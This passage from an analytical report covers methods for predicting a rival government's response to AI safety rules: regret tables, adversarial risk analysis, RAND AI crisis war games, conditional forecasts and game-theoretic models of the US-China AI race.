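| Never speeds up | 8 | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| Speeds up only if there is a rule | 14 | 12 | 2 | 0 |
| Speeds up only if there is no rule | 8 | 18 | 0 | 10 |
| Always speeds up | 14 | 18 | 0 | 4 |
| Highest figure | 14 | 18 | 2 | 10 |

The worst-case test now favours the rule, with a worst case of 14 points against 18 for no rule. It had favoured no rule only because of the assumption that doing nothing would provoke no one. Maximum regret is still 2 points for the rule but has risen to 10 for no rule.

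The break-even condition changes too. If the chance that the rival speeds up is p with the rule and q without it, the risk is 8 + 6p points with the rule and 12 + 6q points without it, so the rule lowers risk unless p − q is more than two thirds. For example, if the rival has a 40 per cent chance of speeding up without the rule and is certain to speed up with it, the risk is still lower with the rule, at 14 points compared with 14.4.

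Adversarial risk analysis can estimate both probabilities from the same guesses about the rival's aims. Suppose that without the rule, speeding up would improve the rival's chance of taking the lead by only 6 percentage points, because its competitors would not be waiting for licences. Its leaders would then speed up only if they valued taking the lead more than avoiding an accident. If the ratio of the value they place on avoiding an accident to the value they place on taking the lead is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 5, the chance that they speed up is 20 per cent. The risk without the rule is then 0.2 × 18 + 0.8 × 12 = 13.2 points, and the rule's advantage grows from 0.4 points to 1.6.

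This correction can also count against a rule. If the rival would have introduced its own safety tests without a rule, but the rule makes it race instead, the total is 14 rather than 10, and the government's regret is 4 points.

### Crisis games with officials

Analysts can ask people to make a rival's decision in a war game instead of calculating it. Participants read about an imaginary crisis and decide what to do, and the organisers then describe what happens next. To measure a reaction to a policy, the organisers would need to run the same scenario with and without the policy and have people who understand the rival play its leaders.

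Girven, a RAND researcher, reports that RAND ran games based on nine advanced AI scenarios 52 times in a year, with more than 1,400 hours of play in total. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Participants playing advisers to the US president learned that China had started a $200 billion programme to build artificial general intelligence within 12 months. They then heard that an American company claimed to have already built it and wanted the government's help.

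Participants who thought getting there first would bring a big advantage recommended more aggressive responses. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage for an understanding with China. A Chinese official thinking of speeding up could learn that the United States might respond by racing or by making an offer, depending on which advisers the president trusted. The game is less useful to an American official who wants to know how China would respond to an American slowdown.

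Other recent games also focused on how governments handle emergencies. Two are described in reports from the same *Infinite Potential* series. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran ten exercises with 119 participants, including senior officials, about a pandemic caused by the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) reported on four runs of a game about a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) covers sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France. At each session, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members while criminals exploited a government-backed AI model.

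A future game may address rivalry more directly. In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommended an exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China's development of advanced AI (CNAS, 2026).

Girven says the aim of RAND's games is preparedness, not prediction, and a few games would be a poor basis for prediction. If a rival sped up in four of six games, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the chance of speeding up would run from about 22 to 96 per cent, too wide to show whether the chance is above two thirds. Games are better at revealing reactions that a modeller might miss. In Two Moonshots, for example, participants considered giving AI companies access to classified data, which would be hard to foresee with a model in which a country can only speed up or slow down.

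### Forecasts that depend on a policy

A conditional forecast gives the probability of an event if something else happens first. One forecast can assume that a government adopts a policy and another that it doesn't, and the difference between them seems to measure the policy's effect.

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* reports on a three-hour workshop that used the IDEA protocol, in which participants investigate a question, make their own estimates, discuss them, and estimate again in private. The organisers then combine the results. Six professional forecasters and five policy experts considered who would control the first AI that speeds up AI research tenfold, assuming that it is developed in the United States by 2035. On average, they gave a 34 per cent chance that the US government would lead the project and acquire the AI. The forecasters averaged 28 per cent and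 the experts 40 per cent.

The condition in that workshop was a technical breakthrough rather than a policy, and the same is true of some larger studies. METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) asked eight experts and ten superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) what would follow if AI matched top human researchers on certain tasks. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, based on a survey in May and June 2026, made many of its forecasts conditional on how fast AI progresses.

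*How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports a Council on Foreign Relations survey of 350 foreign policy experts. More than 70 per cent thought that a binding treaty or a serious AI accident would make AI governance more coherent, and 53 per cent thought that a conflict between the United States and China would fragment it. These figures are the shares of experts who hold each view, not probabilities, so an analyst can't put the 53 per cent into a risk calculation.

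Two small sets of forecasts on the website Metaculus come closer to measuring the effect of a policy. Twelve people forecast when AI would be able to develop AI software. They expected this in April 2027 if the United States did not restrict computing power before 2026, and in July 2028 if it did. The government didn't introduce the restriction, so Metaculus annulled the July 2028 forecast. Nobody can check whether the forecasters were right about the policy's effect, and the same is true of any forecast about a policy that a government rejects.

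In the other set, eleven Metaculus forecasters gave a US-China AI treaty a 1 per cent chance if the United States banned TikTok or forced its sale, and a 5 per cent chance otherwise. These forecasts could differ even if a ban had no effect, because a ban is more likely when relations with China are bad, and bad relations also make a treaty less likely. The 4-point gap therefore doesn't show how much the forecasters thought a ban would reduce the chance of a treaty. Organisers can reduce this problem by asking forecasters to imagine that the government chose between the policies by tossing a coin.

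### Replacing one kind of guess with another

Critics can fairly object that game models replace doubtful probabilities with doubtful assumptions about a rival's aims and rationality. Two RAND models of the race between the United States and China show how much a model's assumptions matter. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, racing is always an equilibrium. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) finds that both countries sabotage each other when they play only once. Abraham and colleagues' model can't produce that result because it doesn't include sabotage as a choice.

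The best reply is that anyone can see these assumptions and challenge them. Abraham and colleagues explicitly assume that both countries have the same information and see the same benefits and risks, and that governments control their companies' choices. A critic can change any of these assumptions and see whether the result still holds. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, for example, disputes the idea that racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does. A critic has much less to challenge when an expert simply gives a 60 per cent chance that China will speed up.

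Researchers can also test some of the assumptions. Rios and Rios Insua cite studies suggesting that terrorists behave fairly rationally, tending to use their limited resources where they can do significant damage with a good chance of success. Paté-Cornell and Guikema, however, acknowledge that people often have inconsistent preferences and neglect probabilities. They suggest prospect theory, a psychological account of how people weigh gains and losses, as an alternative that would need more data. In Fernández Domingos and Han's race experiment, raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 per cent did not make players more careful, so a modeller who had assumed it would could correct that assumption.

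Testing what a particular government wants is much harder. Kardes and Hall (2005), in *Survey of Literature on Strategic Decision Making in the Presence of Adversaries*, observe that states are more likely than terrorists to announce their intentions and are easier to watch. But governments also bluff, as Saddam Hussein did about his weapons, so analysts should check a rival's statements against its actions. Leaders who fear an AI accident would probably fund safety testing and delay a model after a serious failure. If analysts see no sign of this, they should lower their estimate of how bad the leaders think an accident would be, and raise the estimated chance that the rival speeds up above 60 per cent.
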